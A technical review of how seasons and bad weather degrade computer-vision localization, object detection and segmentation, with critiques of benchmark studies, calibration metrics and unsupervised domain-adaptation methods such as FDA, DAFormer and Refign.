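The best methods have nearly solved the ordinary test, but most still encode the season in their descriptors. This matters for anyone who builds a map from drives in different months. BoQ lost 34 points to distant summer images on Nordland but only 0.1 points in a comparable day-and-night test in Oxford. Season may mislead BoQ more than darkness does, but the scenery could also explain some of the gap. Miles of Norwegian forest and field probably look more alike than Oxford's streets, which would make wrong matches more likely.

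A simple correction helps. For each season c, it subtracts the average descriptor μ_c and divides by the standard deviation σ_c:

$$r(x_c) = \frac{x_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Kim and colleagues estimated these statistics on a tenth of the data and found that the correction improved recall on the rest of Nordland when summer images were in the database. The correction requires the season of each image, which is usually clear from the date.

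Scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers divide the railway differently. *Region Matters* (2026), for instance, uses only 2,760 summer queries against the full winter run.

### Streets, parks and forests

The effect of the season depends heavily on what is in the image. *Benchmarking 6DOF Outdoor Visual Localization in Changing Conditions* (Toft, Sattler and colleagues, 2017) introduces two tests that show this. The methods tested are now old, so the contrasts between conditions are more useful than the absolute scores.

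The RobotCar Seasons dataset covers a 10 km route in Oxford that a car drove repeatedly over a year. Its 3D model was built from one overcast November run, and the test was to locate 11,934 images from nine other runs in that model. One method, Active Search, matches small distinctive patches of an image to points in the model. It came within 5 m and 10 degrees of the true camera position and direction for 95.5% of images on an overcast summer day, 93.8% on an overcast winter day and 93.7% in snow, but only 69.1% in direct sun and 3.4% at night. Most of the images show building façades, which look much the same all year.

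CMU Seasons uses an 8.5 km route through Pittsburgh and its suburbs, where there is far more vegetation. Toft and colleagues built the model from a sunny run on 4 April, before the trees had leaves. They also tried NetVLAD, which compares whole images instead of patches. The table shows the percentage of images located within 5 m and 10 degrees:

| Trees | Active Search | NetVLAD |
|---|---|---|
| No foliage | 66.7 | 82.0 |
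| Mixed foliage | 33.9 | 78.4 |
| Foliage | 35.9 | 80.1 |

Foliage nearly halved Active Search's score. Leaves create many similar patches, so the method finds plausible matches in the wrong places. It located only 20.8% of images in parks, compared with 65.1% in urban areas. NetVLAD's score fell by only 2 points, but its location estimates are coarse, and only about a tenth of the images were placed within 25 cm of their true position.

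The model was built from data collected on a leafless day, so the leafless images had the advantage of matching it. A model built in July might well have reversed the order, so these figures don't show that leafy scenes are harder in themselves.

Using several images at once recovered most of the loss. When Toft and colleagues combined whole sequences from the drive, Active Search located 99.3% of the foliage images within 5 m. This is an upper limit, because they gave Active Search the camera's true movements between images.

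In *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) tested newer methods in a harsher place. They drove a wheeled robot, fitted with tracks for the deepest winter months, along six routes in a Quebec forest and collected 64 km of data over a year. The camera-based system ORB-SLAM3 estimates its movement by following distinctive points from frame to frame. In summer, 56% of these points lay in the lower half of the image, but in winter only 1.8% did, because smooth snow has almost no distinctive points. Points on the nearby ground are especially useful for judging distance travelled, and the error in that distance was larger when there were few of them. Ploughed roads were less of a problem. A rear-facing camera also kept more of its points, because it could follow the marks the robot left in the snow.

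The researchers also made maps in June, October and January and tried to localize runs from August, November and March in each of them. ORB-SLAM3 consistently lost its position within the first 100 m, and another camera system, cuVSLAM, could not start. The seasons don't explain all of this, because both systems also failed with the June map and the August runs, and stretches of forest road look much alike in any month.

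Lidar did better, but the seasons still affected it. One method mostly kept its error below 2% across seasons. Another's error reached 44.5% when it compared winter measurements with a summer map, probably because snow had changed the shapes around the robot. A robot can also tilt as it climbs a snowbank, which changes the view of every sensor.

### The missing measurements for detectors

Most research on seasonal change concerns localization, and little of it measures how foliage affects detectors. For example, for the *Boreas* dataset (2022), Burnett, Yoon and colleagues drove a route in Toronto repeatedly from November 2020 to November 2021, recording more than 350 km with a camera, lidar and radar. But all 326,180 labelled object boxes come from sunny weather. None of the eight object-perception datasets they compare, including their own labelled set, covers the seasons. A successor,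 Lisus, Papais and colleagues' *Boreas Road Trip* (2026), adds 643 km on nine routes but also concentrates on localization and on estimating the car's movement.

Localization losses don't reliably predict detection losses. A localization system relies on the background, which the seasons alter. A detector has to find cars and people, which change less, although people put on thick coats and leaves may hide them. The detection loss could therefore be much smaller on an open road and much larger at a junction with an overgrown hedge. Measuring it would require photographing the same signs and crossings every month, estimating how much of each object is hidden, and reporting recall by the amount hidden. Snow images in driving datasets such as ACDC show snow-covered roads, but they don't separate the effect of snow cover from those of falling snow and dull light.

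Mallak and Maalouf (2026) came closest to testing season in isolation. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, they trained networks to steer in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives, and then changed one condition at a time. Going from summer to autumn reduced success by 9.6% on average and going from summer to spring by 15.2%, compared with 31% for going from day to night. Going from autumn to spring reduced it by 84.6%, which is probably not an effect of season alone. One of the autumn-trained models learned from a single recorded drive, so peculiarities of that drive may explain much of the drop.

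The change of season had little effect on a network that used features from BLIP-2, a large pre-trained vision model. After training on summer scenes, it succeeded in 96.6% of autumn runs and 98.2% of spring runs. Staying on the road is easier than spotting a child behind a bush, so these results are only weak evidence that detectors would cope as well.

### Matching an aerial view to last season's map

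An aircraft without satellite positioning can find out where it is by comparing the ground below with a stored satellite image. Engineers have worked on this technique, visual terrain-relative navigation, since the 1960s. A common version slides the camera image I over the map M and calculates a correlation at each offset u:

$$C(u) = \frac{\sum_x (I(x)-\bar I)\,(M(x+u)-\bar M_u)}{\sqrt{\sum_x (I(x)-\bar I)^2\;\sum_x (M(x+u)-\bar M_u)^2}}$$

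The bars denote averages over the overlapping area, and the offset with the highest C gives the position. Brightening the whole image or stretching its contrast leaves C unchanged, so the method still works on a dull day, but it is not robust to changes in which parts are bright and which are dark. For example, a gravel road might have a brightness of 0.6 and the grass around it 0.3. In winter, the ploughed road is at 0.4 and the snow beside it at 0.9, so C at the correct position is −1, the lowest possible value.

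Anthony Fragoso, Connor Lee, Austin McCoy and Soon-Jo Chung addressed this problem in *A Seasonally-Invariant Deep Transform for Visual Terrain-Relative Navigation*, published in *Science Robotics* in 2021. Their network transforms an image so that seasonal differences are much weaker, and an ordinary matching algorithm then uses the result to estimate the aircraft's position. The network is a U-Net, according to *General Place Recognition Survey* (2024). A U-Net first shrinks the image to summarize large areas and then restores its size, so roads and ridges stay where they were. Any shift in the transformed image would cause an error in the estimated position.

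The training is self-supervised, so nobody has to label trees or fields. Keeping the conventional matcher also helps because its correlation scores still indicate how trustworthy a match is, whereas a network that outputs only a position provides no such measure.

Caltech's *Deep learning makes visual terrain-relative navigation more practical* describes an experiment in locating images of summer foliage on a map made when the trees were bare. Conventional correlation failed in 50% of attempts. With the transform, 92% of attempts found the right match, and the system could identify the other 8% as unreliable beforehand. Identifying unreliable matches may be more valuable than the higher success rate, because an aircraft can rely on other instruments for a while if its position is missing, but a wrong position marked as reliable can lead it off course.

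According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the team also simulated a drone flight over forest in north-west Connecticut, where the terrain was steeper than in the training areas. The simulation is good evidence that the network had not just memorized particular landmarks, but weaker evidence about real flight, where vibration, blur and exposure also affect the image. The method works best at high altitude, where large shapes that persist all year dominate the view. Finding a runway in the image is a separate task.

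Caltech presents the work as the first to make this kind of navigation function in any season, though Goforth and Lucey (2018), in *Aligning Across Large Gaps in Time*, had already trained networks on satellite images to align views from different seasons.

Later work on drones matches images differently. *LSVL* (2022) projects a section of the drone's image onto the ground plane and summarizes it as a compact descriptor, much as place-recognition methods do. It doesn't search for distinctive local points because very few may be visible after snowfall, especially when the image covers only a small patch of ground. Training relies on satellite images because they show the same ground in many seasons and comparable drone images are scarce.

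### Why a few months of testing are not enough

Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector's error rate follows the year smoothly, with t in months after mid-January:

$$e(t) = 10 + 5\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{12}\right)$$

The detector's error rate is 15% in mid-January and 5% in mid-July. A team that tests from June through August measures an average of 5.5%, and the true rate stays between 5% and 6.5% during those months. The detector appears stable, and the team can't tell from these results that the error rate reaches 15% in January.

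In a campaign that runs from September to November, the error rises from 6.5% to 13.5%, and the team might reasonably blame an ageing camera or a recent software update. They can't tell from three months of data that the rate will fall again in spring.

Real seasons change less smoothly than a cosine. Snow can cover a town overnight and a storm can strip its trees in a day, so a team that tests every few weeks may miss the transition. Boxan and colleagues spent 35 days in the field over a year but still had too little data from spring to include it in their sensor comparison.

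Testing in the southern hemisphere would provide winter in July, but it would also change the streets, signs and vegetation. Testing in one place for twelve months avoids the change of location but covers only one winter, which may have been unusually mild.

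## Detection losses and how much of them weather explains

Detectors trained on clear-day images usually score lower on bad-weather images, and papers tend to attribute the drop to the weather. But those images often also come from a different country and camera, and the score alone can't show which change caused the drop. A study from November 2026 has this problem.

### Five detectors trained on clear days

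Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, the American collection. They then tested them, without any adaptation, on 3,563 other clear BDD100K images and on ACDC images of fog, rain, snow and night, counting only cars, buses, trucks and people. Three of the detectors are single-stage YOLO networks. Faster R-CNN is a two-stage network, and DETR uses a transformer to predict all the boxes in an image as one set. The table gives their mAP50:

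| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.608 | 0.425 | 0.461 | 0.256 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.505 | 0.514 | 0.316 |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.317 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.600 | 0.452 | 0.470 | 0.278 |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.181 | 0.211 | 0.104 |

Every detector Mahin and colleagues tested did worst at night, losing between 50% and 63% of its clear-weather score. Fog appears almost harmless, and three detectors scored higher in fog than in clear weather. The study's loss figures don't show these gains because Mahin and colleagues set negative losses to zero. Faster R-CNN's 7% gain, for example, appears as a loss of 0.00%.

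They also rank the detectors by the share of the clear-weather score that each one keeps on average. Faster R-CNN ranks first with 0.80, but a low clear-weather score makes a high share easier to reach, and YOLO11m beats Faster R-CNN in every column of the table. DETR ranks last with 0.69. Its clear-weather score is so low that its training probably went badly, perhaps because the shared learning rate was ten times the one DETR's designers used, so its result is poor evidence about transformers in bad weather.

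The losses differ greatly by class. This table gives YOLO11m's scores, with the number of labelled objects in brackets:

| Class | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.831 (39,711) | 0.826 (2,134) | 0.784 (7,197) | 0.835 (2,371) | 0.652 (2,000) |
| Bus | 0.623 (754) | 0.693 (23) | 0.299 (200) | 0.260 (68) | 0.139 (57) |
| Truck | 0.634 (2,205) | 0.659 (401) | 0.499 (553) | 0.392 (173) | 0.057 (22) |
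| Person | 0.639 (4,242) | 0.573 (238) | 0.488 (1,826) | 0.575 (778) | 0.418 (829) |

At night the score fell by 22% for cars, 35% for people, 78% for buses and 91% for trucks. In rain it fell by 6% for cars and 52% for buses.

Since mAP gives each class equal weight, a few objects from a rare class can shift the average considerably. In fog, YOLO11m's score for people fell by 10%, but a gain on 23 buses more than offset this. Without the buses, the average falls by about 2%. At night, buses and trucks make up only 79 of the 2,908 objects but account for nearly three quarters of the fall in mAP50. For cars and people alone, the loss at night is 27% rather than 54%.

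The size of the rain set is another reason to doubt the rain results. Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images, but ACDC contains only 1,000, of which 500 have public labels. Adding all 1,003 clear-weather images with public labels would bring the total to only 1,503. The object counts are also too high. Across the four conditions, Mahin and colleagues count 15,199 cars, buses and trucks and 3,671 people, while Sakaridis and colleagues count about 10,400 vehicles and 2,500 humans in ACDC's public labels for bad conditions. The fog, snow and night sets each have just under 500 images, as expected, so the surplus seems to be in the rain set. The rain scores are provisional until someone explains it.

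### Why a zero loss does not make fog harmless

Let A stand for BDD100K's roads, cameras and traffic and B for ACDC's, and let S be a detector's score. The difference that Mahin and colleagues measured for fog has two parts:

$$S_{\text{clear}}(A) - S_{\text{fog}}(B) = \big[S_{\text{clear}}(A) - S_{\text{clear}}(B)\big] + \big[S_{\text{clear}}(B) - S_{\text{fog}}(B)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of moving to different scenes, and the second is the effect of fog. For YOLO11m, the left side is −0.006. If YOLO11m would have scored 0.80 on ACDC's foggy scenes in clear weather, fog lowered its score by 0.11, but if it would have scored 0.65, fog raised its score slightly. The study doesn't distinguish these cases, though ACDC's labelled clear-weather images could have provided an estimate of the missing clear-weather score.

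The scenes differ between the datasets. The clear BDD100K images contain 11 cars each on average and the foggy ACDC images about 4, so cars in the clear images probably hide each other more often. ACDC was recorded on Swiss roads, with the camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night. ACDC's labels also make the losses look larger, because they include objects in invalid regions, where no human could find them from the foggy frame alone.

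The change of country may hurt bus detection as much as the weather does. YOLO11m's precision for buses was about 0.39 in fog, rain and snow, compared with 0.67 in the clear American images. The similar drop in all three conditions suggests a cause that the ACDC images share. One possible cause is trams, which were not among the four classes and may have been mistaken for buses. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, show an ACDC night scene in which another version of Faster R-CNN labels a rail vehicle as a bus with a confidence of 0.999.

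The contents of a scene can affect detection more than fog does. The best evidence comes from *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, a Bosch paper by Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025). They trained the detector EVA-02 on labelled ACDC images from all conditions and tested it on other ACDC images. Its average precision, over several IoU thresholds, was 53.0 in fog, 47.0 in snow, 36.1 in rain, 32.3 in clear weather and 25.6 at night. A version trained only on ACDC's clear and night images also did much better in fog (46.2) than in clear weather (32.0), so training on fog images doesn't explain the high score.

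Shapiro and colleagues found from the labels that the clear images had smaller objects and more of the classes that EVA-02 detects less well. They consider this a likely cause of the gap but did not rescore the detector on objects of matching size and class. Even so, a gap of 14 to 21 points in favour of fog, within one country and one dataset, is much larger than the differences Mahin and colleagues found in fog.

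### The 22 trucks

All three YOLO detectors have a reported recall of 0.2273 for trucks at night, which means each found 5 of the 22 trucks in the set. With so few trucks, the exact 95% interval for the true recall runs from about 8% to 45%.

In clear weather YOLO11m found 59% of trucks, so a loss at night is very likely, but it could be anywhere from 14 to 51 percentage points. This interval assumes that the trucks are independent. ACDC's images from one recording are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, so a car following a slow truck could still photograph it more than once, which would make the interval too narrow.

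Faster R-CNN found 9 of the 22 trucks, DETR found 8 and YOLO11m found 5, but these differences could be due to chance. The case for Faster R-CNN over YOLO11m is strongest if it found the same five trucks plus four more. Even then, if the two detectors were equally good, all four differences would favour the same one in 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, of such tests. Faster R-CNN may also have found more trucks because it used a lower cut-off, since the reported precision implies that it drew about 118 false truck boxes, compared with about 35 for YOLO11m.

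The rarity of trucks in the night images also lowers the average precision. If those images had contained 401 trucks, as the fog images did, the same recall would have given YOLO11m 91 correct boxes. With the same 35 false boxes, its precision would have been about 0.72 instead of 0.13. Much of the 91% loss for trucks may therefore come from their rarity.

### Designs that isolate the weather better

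One improvement is to record the same routes with the same camera in clear and bad weather. Sakaridis and colleagues trained two detectors, including the single-stage FCOS, on Cityscapes and tested them on ACDC's clear and bad-weather images. The table gives each detector's mAP50 in per cent, averaged over eight classes.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 25.9 | 19.7 | 23.9 | 29.2 | 14.4 |
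| FCOS | 26.3 | 22.0 | 22.6 | 28.4 | 14.4 |

When the country and camera model are the same, fog does lower detection scores, by 24% for Faster R-CNN and 16% for FCOS. Night lowers each by about 45%. But snow seems to improve both detectors, so some confounding must remain. The clear test images come from all four groups of routes, so the snow score can't be compared with a score on clear images from the same routes alone. The traffic on a route also changes between visits.

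Faster R-CNN's score for cars was higher in ACDC's bad conditions (51.9) than in clear weather (45.4), but its score for riders, meaning people on bicycles or motorcycles, fell from 32.2 to 12.2. Its scores for the bicycles and motorcycles themselves roughly halved. Mahin and colleagues could not have found these drops in their BDD100K study, because its four classes did not include riders, bicycles or motorcycles.

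Comparing conditions within one dataset keeps the labelling rules the same, and usually the camera too. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2020 review, takes detectors trained on clear BDD100K images and tests them on rainy images from the same dataset. *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021) compares day and night within three driving datasets. At night, the camera-based detector YOLOv3 lost 38% of its mAP on Waymo and nuScenes and 47% on A\*3D.

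That older study also tested PointPillars, a lidar detector, which serves as a useful control and improved by about 3% at night. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should hardly affect it, but small or distant objects would make detection harder for it too. Its improvement suggests that the night scenes were not much harder apart from the darkness, and that darkness caused most of the camera detector's loss. The control is imperfect because the objects that are hard to detect with lidar are not all the same as those that are hard to detect with a camera.

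Only a matched-object design, in which the same objects appear in every condition, removes the mix of objects as an explanation. Li and colleagues took all 7,481 labelled images from KITTI and added fog, darkness, rain, falling snow or snow on the ground at nine strengths. The road users, the camera and the labels stayed the same. They scored three detectors by F1, which combines correct boxes (TP), false alarms (FP) and missed vehicles (FN):

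$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

On the original images, YOLO11s scored 0.782, Faster R-CNN 0.734 and RT-DETR-L 0.699. With the strongest darkening and medium fog (visibility of about 100 m), the order reversed, with RT-DETR-L at 0.667, Faster R-CNN at 0.663 and YOLO11s at 0.643. YOLO11s lost 18% of its score on the same vehicles.

How much weather degrades detection also depends on the detector. Li and colleagues tried to predict whether a detector would reach an F1 of 0.65 in a given mixture of conditions. Predictions based on the detector's own tests at other settings were wrong in about 1% of cases, compared with 34.5% for predictions based on another detector's tests. Their design establishes the effect of the edits, but not whether natural fog and darkness on a new road would have the same effect.

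Overall recall can hide changes even when the objects are matched. It stays the same if a detector misses ten pedestrians in fog that it found in clear weather, but finds ten parked cars that it had missed. Pham (2026), in *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation*, compares two ways of training a detector by sorting individual objects into those that both versions find, those that only one finds and those that both miss. The images have artificial Gaussian degradation instead of weather, but the same method would work for matched clear and foggy images.

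Researchers can use real water and fog with fixed objects in a test hall. Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, placed a car and a pedestrian dummy at distances from 5 to 50 m in a hall in Ingolstadt and measured the visibility or the rain rate. At 40 m in rain of 100 mm an hour, DETR detected the pedestrian with a confidence of 0.87, while YOLO11x produced no box above the cut-off of 0.5. But the published comparison uses only confidence scores for one dummy and gives no false alarm rates. A detector with inflated confidence scores would pass the cut-off more easily without being any better at detecting pedestrians.

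### Why good calibration does not rule out missed objects

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Mahin and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N boxes into M groups by confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

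Here B_m is a group of boxes, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. The terms cover only boxes the detector has drawn, so a pedestrian without a box does not affect the result.

Suppose 100 pedestrians cross a street by day, and a detector draws 80 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.9. If 72 of the boxes are correct, the ECE is zero, and the detector misses 28 people. At night it draws 20 boxes with the same confidence, and 18 are correct. The ECE is still zero, but the detector now misses 82 people.

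In the study by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m's expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.021 in clear weather to 0.014 at night, even as its recall fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for cars and from 0.55 to 0.36 for people. The paper describes the YOLO detectors' confidence as reliable in all conditions, which is fair for the boxes as a group but doesn't make the detectors safe at night. DETR's ECE, by contrast, rose from 0.44 to 0.58, and even the clear-weather value indicates that its confidence scores were badly wrong.

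Two versions of ECE designed for detectors, D-ECE and LaECE, also ignore missed objects, according to *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023). *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends treating misses separately because they have no confidence score. Crediting a detector for correctly drawing no boxes is also hard, because the objects absent from an empty street cannot be counted.

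Measuring misses requires labels for the objects themselves. Taylor (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, used such labels to set a separate confidence cut-off for each kind of weather, aiming for YOLOv8x to miss at most 20% of objects. On held-out images from DAWN, a collection of traffic scenes in bad weather, these cut-offs met the target in every condition, while a single cut-off for all weather failed in fog. However, the method produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image across the conditions in DAWN and BDD100K.

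Taylor therefore also lets the user state how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability p of containing a real object, discarding it has an expected cost of λp, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. It is worth keeping when

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 9, the detector keeps any box with at least a 10% chance of being real. This can help it detect a faintly visible pedestrian whose box has a low score, but not one for whom the network proposes no box.

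## Adapting a model with unlabelled images of bad conditions

A detector needs a better network to find the pedestrians it misses entirely, and the most direct way to get one is to train it on labelled images of fog, rain, snow and darkness. Labelling ACDC's 1,600 training images takes about 5,300 hours, at 3.3 hours per image, while recording the video took several days of driving. Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) is meant to provide most of the benefit without labelling any of that video.

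Most of this research concerns segmenters and uses a standard test. The source domain is Cityscapes with labels, the target domain is ACDC's training images without labels, and the score is mIoU on ACDC's 2,000 test images. Many papers also use Dark Zurich, a set of night street scenes with 2,416 unlabelled training images, 50 labelled validation images and 151 labelled test images.

### Making source and target look alike

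Adversarial feature alignment adds a second network, called a discriminator. It takes the segmenter's internal features, or its output, and estimates the probability D that they come from a source image. Training alternates between two steps. One adjusts the discriminator to separate source from target. The other adjusts the segmenter to label source images correctly and, at the same time, to make the discriminator take target images for source images:

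$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{seg}}(x_s, y_s) - \lambda \log D(F(x_t))$$

Here x_s is a source image with labels y_s, x_t is an unlabelled target image, F computes the features, and λ weights the second term. If the discriminator can no longer separate the domains, the features contain little information about the weather, so the layers that turn features into classes should work equally well on both domains.

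The discriminator's weakness is that it compares whole distributions without target labels. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* that aligning the distributions does not guarantee that the classes stay separate. If the features of night sky land where those of daytime buildings lie, the two domains can overlap perfectly while every night-sky pixel gets the wrong label. Differences in image content also cause classes to be mismatched. If trees fill 15% of the clear images and 30% of the foggy ones, a perfect match requires half of the foggy tree features to match those of other classes.

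Fourier domain adaptation (FDA) changes the images instead of the features. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine texture. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests lie. FDA gives a labelled source image the low-frequency amplitudes of a target image and keeps everything else:

$$x_{s \to t} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M A_t + (1-M) A_s,\; P_s\big)$$

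A and P are the amplitudes and phases, and M is 1 for the lowest frequencies and 0 for the rest. Because the phases stay the same, outlines remain in place and the source labels still fit. The segmenter then trains on the altered images. *FRIEREN* (Shen, 2025) describes FDA as an efficient variant of image translation, since it needs no trained translation network.

In the simplest case, M covers only the zero frequency, which is the average brightness. If the clear image averages 0.5 and the foggy one 0.7, every pixel becomes 0.2 brighter. A coat at 0.10 and the road behind it at 0.40 become 0.30 and 0.60, so the contrast between them is still 0.30, whether the person is 10 m away or 100 m. Real fog would reduce that contrast, and would reduce it more at 100 m. If M also covers other low frequencies, the swap brings in the target's broad colours and gradients, but it still doesn't depend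 on distance.

### How much of the gap the methods closed in 2021

Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight UDA methods on ACDC, all with the same segmentation network, DeepLabv2. The source-only model scored 38.0 mIoU and the supervised reference 55.3, so there were 17.3 points to recover. FDA reached 45.7, which gives

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{45.7 - 38.0}{55.3 - 38.0} = \frac{7.7}{17.3} \approx 45\%$$

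The same calculation for the other methods, and for models trained with a few ACDC labels, gives:

| Model | mIoU | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ACDC labels | 49.3 | 65% |
| 100 ACDC labels | 47.1 | 53% |
| FDA | 45.7 | 45% |
| CLAN | 39.0 | 6% |
| BDL | 37.7 | −2% |
| MRNet | 36.1 | −11% |
| SIM | 34.6 | −20% |
| AdaptSegNet | 33.4 | −27% |
| CRST | 32.8 | −30% |
| ADVENT | 32.7 | −31% |

Six of the eight methods made the segmenter worse. All had done well at adapting from computer-game images to real photographs, a problem that is easier to set up, and most researchers had tested them only on that. The scores for individual classes fit the objection to adversarial alignment. The adversarial method AdaptSegNet lowered the IoU for poles from 19.7 to 4.3 and for traffic signs from 27.7 to 9.7. ADVENT, also adversarial, lowered the IoU for sky from 44.2 to 18.3.

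Training on a hundred labelled images worked better than every method of adapting the model with unlabelled ones. Labelling those images took about 330 hours, so in 2021 a team with a modest budget was better off paying for labels.

The methods did somewhat better when they adapted to only one condition at a time. FDA then closed 67% of the gap in rain, 46% at night, 40% in snow and 32% in fog. Of the seven methods in this test, only FDA improved the score in snow. Its result was weakest in fog, where its failure to account for distance should do the most harm, but one result is weak evidence for that explanation.

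### Learning from the model's own labels

Most newer methods use self-training, in which a model labels the target images itself and then trains on those labels, called pseudo-labels. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, describe the usual version, which goes back to a 2022 method called DAFormer. It keeps two copies of the network, a teacher and a student:

1. The teacher takes a target image and gives each pixel its most probable class.
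2. The method pastes regions from a source image, with their true labels, onto the target image and distorts the colours.
3. The student trains on this mixed image and on ordinary source images, with extra weight on source images that contain rare classes.
4. The teacher's parameters θ′ move slightly towards the student's parameters θ:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta' + (1-\alpha)\,\theta, \qquad \alpha = 0.999$$

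With this α, the teacher is roughly an average of the student over the last thousand updates, so its labels change more slowly and contain less noise. The student sees a distorted image, which makes its task harder than the teacher's. This difference lets the student improve on the labels it trains on.

HRDA, the successor to DAFormer, adds a second resolution. It processes a large part of the scene coarsely and a smaller crop in full detail, and learned weights set how much each contributes at every pixel. The coarse view helps with large surfaces such as road and pavement, and the detailed crop helps with distant people and poles. On the ACDC test set, HRDA scored 68.0, compared with 55.4 for DAFormer.

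A pseudo-label can be wrong, and training on it then makes the error more confident. Suppose a pixel of snow-covered pavement has a probability p of 0.55 for "road" and 0.45 for "pavement". The pseudo-label is "road". Write z for log(p / (1 − p)). With two classes, a gradient step of size 1 on the usual cross-entropy loss changes z by

$$z \leftarrow z + (1 - p)$$

If the teacher copied the student, p would rise to 0.66, 0.73 and 0.78 in three steps. If the pixel had started at 0.45, the pseudo-label would have been "pavement", and three steps would have lowered p to 0.22. A small difference in the starting value therefore determines which class the model ends up predicting with high confidence.

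Confidence thresholds only partly prevent this. DAFormer gives all the pseudo-labels in an image the same weight, equal to the share of pixels whose confidence exceeds a threshold. If 70% of the pixels pass, the doubtful patch of pavement gets a weight of 0.7 like everything else. Judging each pixel separately would help only if confidence tracked correctness. *Unsupervised Collaborative Domain Adaptation for Driving Scene Parsing* (Fan, Shu and colleagues, 2026) argues that confidence scores are often too poorly calibrated for that, and that discarding every doubtful region also removes the difficult parts of the scene, where the model has most to learn. Its method compares several models trained on different source data, which can expose a mistake unless all the models share it.

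### From day to night by way of twilight

Because adaptation depends so much on the model's first guesses about the unlabelled images, one remedy is to adapt in smaller steps. MGCDA, from a 2020 paper by Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, adapts a daytime segmenter to twilight and then to night. Twilight still provides enough light for most of the first guesses to be right.

Each stage uses two kinds of training image. The first kind consists of labelled daytime images that an image-translation network has darkened to look like the new stage. Their labels remain correct, but the darkness is artificial. The second kind consists of real photographs with labels inferred by the model from the previous stage. In simplified form, the loss for the model φ_z at stage z is

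$$\mathcal{L}_z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\phi_z(\tilde{x}_i^{\,z}),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \mu\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(\phi_z(u_j),\, \hat{y}_j\big)$$

where x̃ is a darkened image with human labels y, u is a real photograph with inferred labels ŷ, ℓ is the error on one image, and μ balances the two terms. The first term keeps the model anchored to human labels, so wrong inferred labels cannot take over training completely.

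As a second safeguard, MGCDA uses the car's position to match each dark photograph with a daytime photograph of the same place, which is why the method is called "map-guided". It then uses the geometry of the two views to project the daytime prediction onto the dark image and correct its labels.

On ACDC, MGCDA raised the RefineNet segmenter's score from 43.7 to 48.7, against a supervised reference of 65.3. The final score is 3 points higher than FDA's, but the gain closes only 23% of the gap, about half of FDA's share. This is because RefineNet had more to gain from labels than DeepLabv2 did. Ranking methods by the percentage of the gap they close is therefore fair only if they use the same network.

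### Borrowing from a clear view of the same place

Refign (2023) keeps the paired photographs and, as Künzel, Hilsmann and Eisert (2023), in *BTSeg*, note, drops both the twilight stage and the darkened images. Two photographs taken from roughly the same position never line up exactly, so a separate matching network first warps the clear view onto the bad one. It learned to match points from a large collection of internet photographs, and it also outputs a confidence for each pixel's match. Refign then blends the two predictions before it assigns a pseudo-label:

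$$\hat{p} = (1-a)\,p_{\text{bad}} + a\,p_{\text{clear}}$$

The weight a is larger where the match is reliable and the prediction from the bad image is uncertain. For the snowy pavement, p_bad for "road" was 0.55. If the clear view gives "road" 0.05 and a is 0.5, the blended probability is 0.30. The pseudo-label changes to "pavement", and self-training then reinforces the correct label.

Cars and people will have moved between the two visits, so the clear view helps much less with them. The method needs the paired photographs only during training, and a car using the finished model needs only its camera.

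The scores for road and sky suggest that this correction matters a great deal. SegFormer, in the first two rows, has the same type of encoder as DAFormer but has trained only on Cityscapes:

| Segmenter | Road | Sky | All classes (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer, source-only, half resolution | 76.4 | 76.5 | 50.7 |
| SegFormer, source-only, full resolution | 85.7 | 84.2 | 59.3 |
| DAFormer | 58.4 | 51.3 | 55.4 |
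| DAFormer with Refign | 89.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 |
| HRDA | 88.3 | 85.9 | 68.0 |

DAFormer does worse than either version of SegFormer on road and sky, the two classes one would expect to be easiest. The networks differ in other ways, so this comparison alone does not prove that self-training lowered the scores. But adding Refign to DAFormer raises its score on road by 31 points and on sky by 44, as one would expect if bad pseudo-labels had been the cause. Li and colleagues also report specific confusions, such as snowy sky with road and foggy sky with buildings.

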